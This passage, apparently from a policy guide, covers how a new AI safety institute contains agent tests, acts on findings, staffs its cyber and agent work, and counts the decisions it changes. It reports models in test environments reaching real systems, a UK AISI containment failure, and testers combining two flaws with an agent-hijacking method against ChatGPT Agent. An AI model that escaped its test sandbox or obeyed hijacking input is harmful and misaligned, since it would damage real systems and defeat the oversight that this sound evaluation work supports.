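- Agents have no internet access unless someone has justified it for that test, and then only to approved sites.
- Staff or software watch each run as it happens and can stop it.
- The instructions state what is out of bounds, and someone has checked that the task can be solved without going there.
- The environment limits the damage even if an agent ignores its instructions.
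- The team has rehearsed shutting everything down and knows whom to notify.

Under these conditions, an agent that can't download its usual tools may look less capable than it is. The team can install common tools in advance, and a slightly low estimate is reasonable in the first year in exchange for safer testing.

Renting a ready-made environment doesn't remove the danger. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models using outside companies' test environments had reached real systems. Irregular found that one fault in a single test scenario had caused the cases its customers disclosed. The column recommends recording how the evaluator configured every run. An institute that later discovered a fault could then identify the unsound results and the outsiders it had to warn.

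### From a finding to a decision

The quickest remedy is often for the developer to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says this kind of collaboration has improved security, though the company had every reason to fix this fault. A developer might be more reluctant to act on a finding that would delay a launch.

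The developer of a dangerous open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the institute should send its findings to defenders, such as the cyber agency or hospitals. If companies have to change their behaviour and won't do it voluntarily, only a regulator or a minister can help. The institute should know which of these audiences it is writing for before it starts drafting.

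The document can be short. It should restate the decision, give the result and its uncertainty, set out the options and ask for a reply by a set date. The institute should deliver it privately when publication would help attackers before a fix is ready, and publish it when many organisations need to act. If the recipient expresses great interest but makes no decision by the agreed date, the institute should treat this as a warning sign and go to the more senior official named in the agreement.

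### An example with 30 staff

In this invented example, a country has a cyber agency that can act on warnings but can't test models. The country's institute has no agreement with a developer and starts the year with 30 technical staff, about as many as CSIS found at the larger established institutes in 2024. It chooses cyberattacks as its first domain and agents that act without instruction as its second, because the two can share equipment. The table shows how many staff do each part of the work.

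| Quarter | Common platform | Cyberattacks | Uninstructed agents | Reserve | Due by the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 4 | 4 | Signed question and agreements; a test environment that outsiders have tried to break out of; a published cyber test repeated on an open model |
| Second | 8 | 14 | 4 | 4 | Open models tested on a simulated hospital network; briefing for the health ministry |
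| Third | 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 | The ministry's written decision; the hospital test repeated with human defenders; first test of uninstructed behaviour |
| Fourth | 4 | 10 | 12 | 4 | Advice on agents for the office that buys government software; a check on what hospitals changed; review of priorities |
| Total, staff-years | 7 | 12 | 7 | 4 | |

The platform takes 7 staff-years, down from 10 in the earlier estimate, because the institute borrows most of its software. The cyber team gets more than the 8 staff-years estimated, because it has to learn about hospital equipment and follow up its advice. The second team stays small until the platform works and the ministry has the hospital results.

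In quiet weeks, the four people in reserve run published tests on new models and follow research on biological weapons and manipulation, which gives the institute minimum coverage of both topics. If an incident happens or a developer offers a week with an unreleased model, they can switch to that without delaying the hospital test.

Few institutes will have 30 people on the first day. If this one had 6 in the first quarter and added 8 in each of the next three, it would have 18 staff-years instead of 30. It would do better to keep about 10 staff-years for cyberattacks and 5 for the platform, and divide the remaining 3 between the second domain and the reserve, because cutting everything by two-fifths might leave two teams that are both too small.

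### When to review the priorities

A review every six months will catch slow changes, but some events should prompt one at once:

- **A saturated test.** If new models succeed in nearly every run, the institute should build or borrow a harder test, or move the staff elsewhere.
- **A new incident.** This matters most when it involves a threat that the institute had judged unlikely or a route that its tests don't cover.
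- **Another body taking over the work.** The institute can hand over its tests and put its staff where they add more.
- **A change in access.** A new agreement may make biological tests worthwhile, while losing one may leave a team with nothing current to study.
- **Advice that nobody uses.** After two findings without a decision, the institute should find another recipient or stop that line of work.
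- **A failure of containment.** In July 2026 UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models.

At each review, the institute should put the new estimates into its scoring formula and move people only if the order of priorities changes by more than the likely error. Changing priorities after every alarming headline would keep teams from finishing anything, but if nobody reopens the estimates after several serious incidents, the reviews have become a formality.

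### Counting decisions, not reports

Wählisch would track what followed from an institute's work, such as a changed model, a prevented incident, stronger defences for critical infrastructure or test tools that other bodies adopted. Reports and tested models are easy to count, but an institute can produce many of both without affecting anything. The hospital project would count as stronger defences only if the hospitals installed updates sooner. The ministry's new deadline is an early sign of success, but the institute still has to check whether they did.

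It can be hard to tell whether the institute caused a decision, because officials may say they would have acted anyway or credit the institute out of politeness. Before delivering a result, the institute can ask the recipient to write down what it would do without one. The evaluation probably mattered if the ministry planned to keep the 30-day deadline and then chose seven days, but it added little if the ministry had already planned on seven.

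Reassuring results should also count when an institute measures its effect on decisions. If a ministry cancels an expensive emergency measure because a well-run test found little danger, the test has changed a decision just as a warning would. An institute that counted only new restrictions would have a reason to exaggerate danger.

One or two changed decisions would be a good result for a first year. Some of these decisions will have to stay secret, but the institute can publish totals and anonymised cases, and let an outside auditor with security clearance check the rest.
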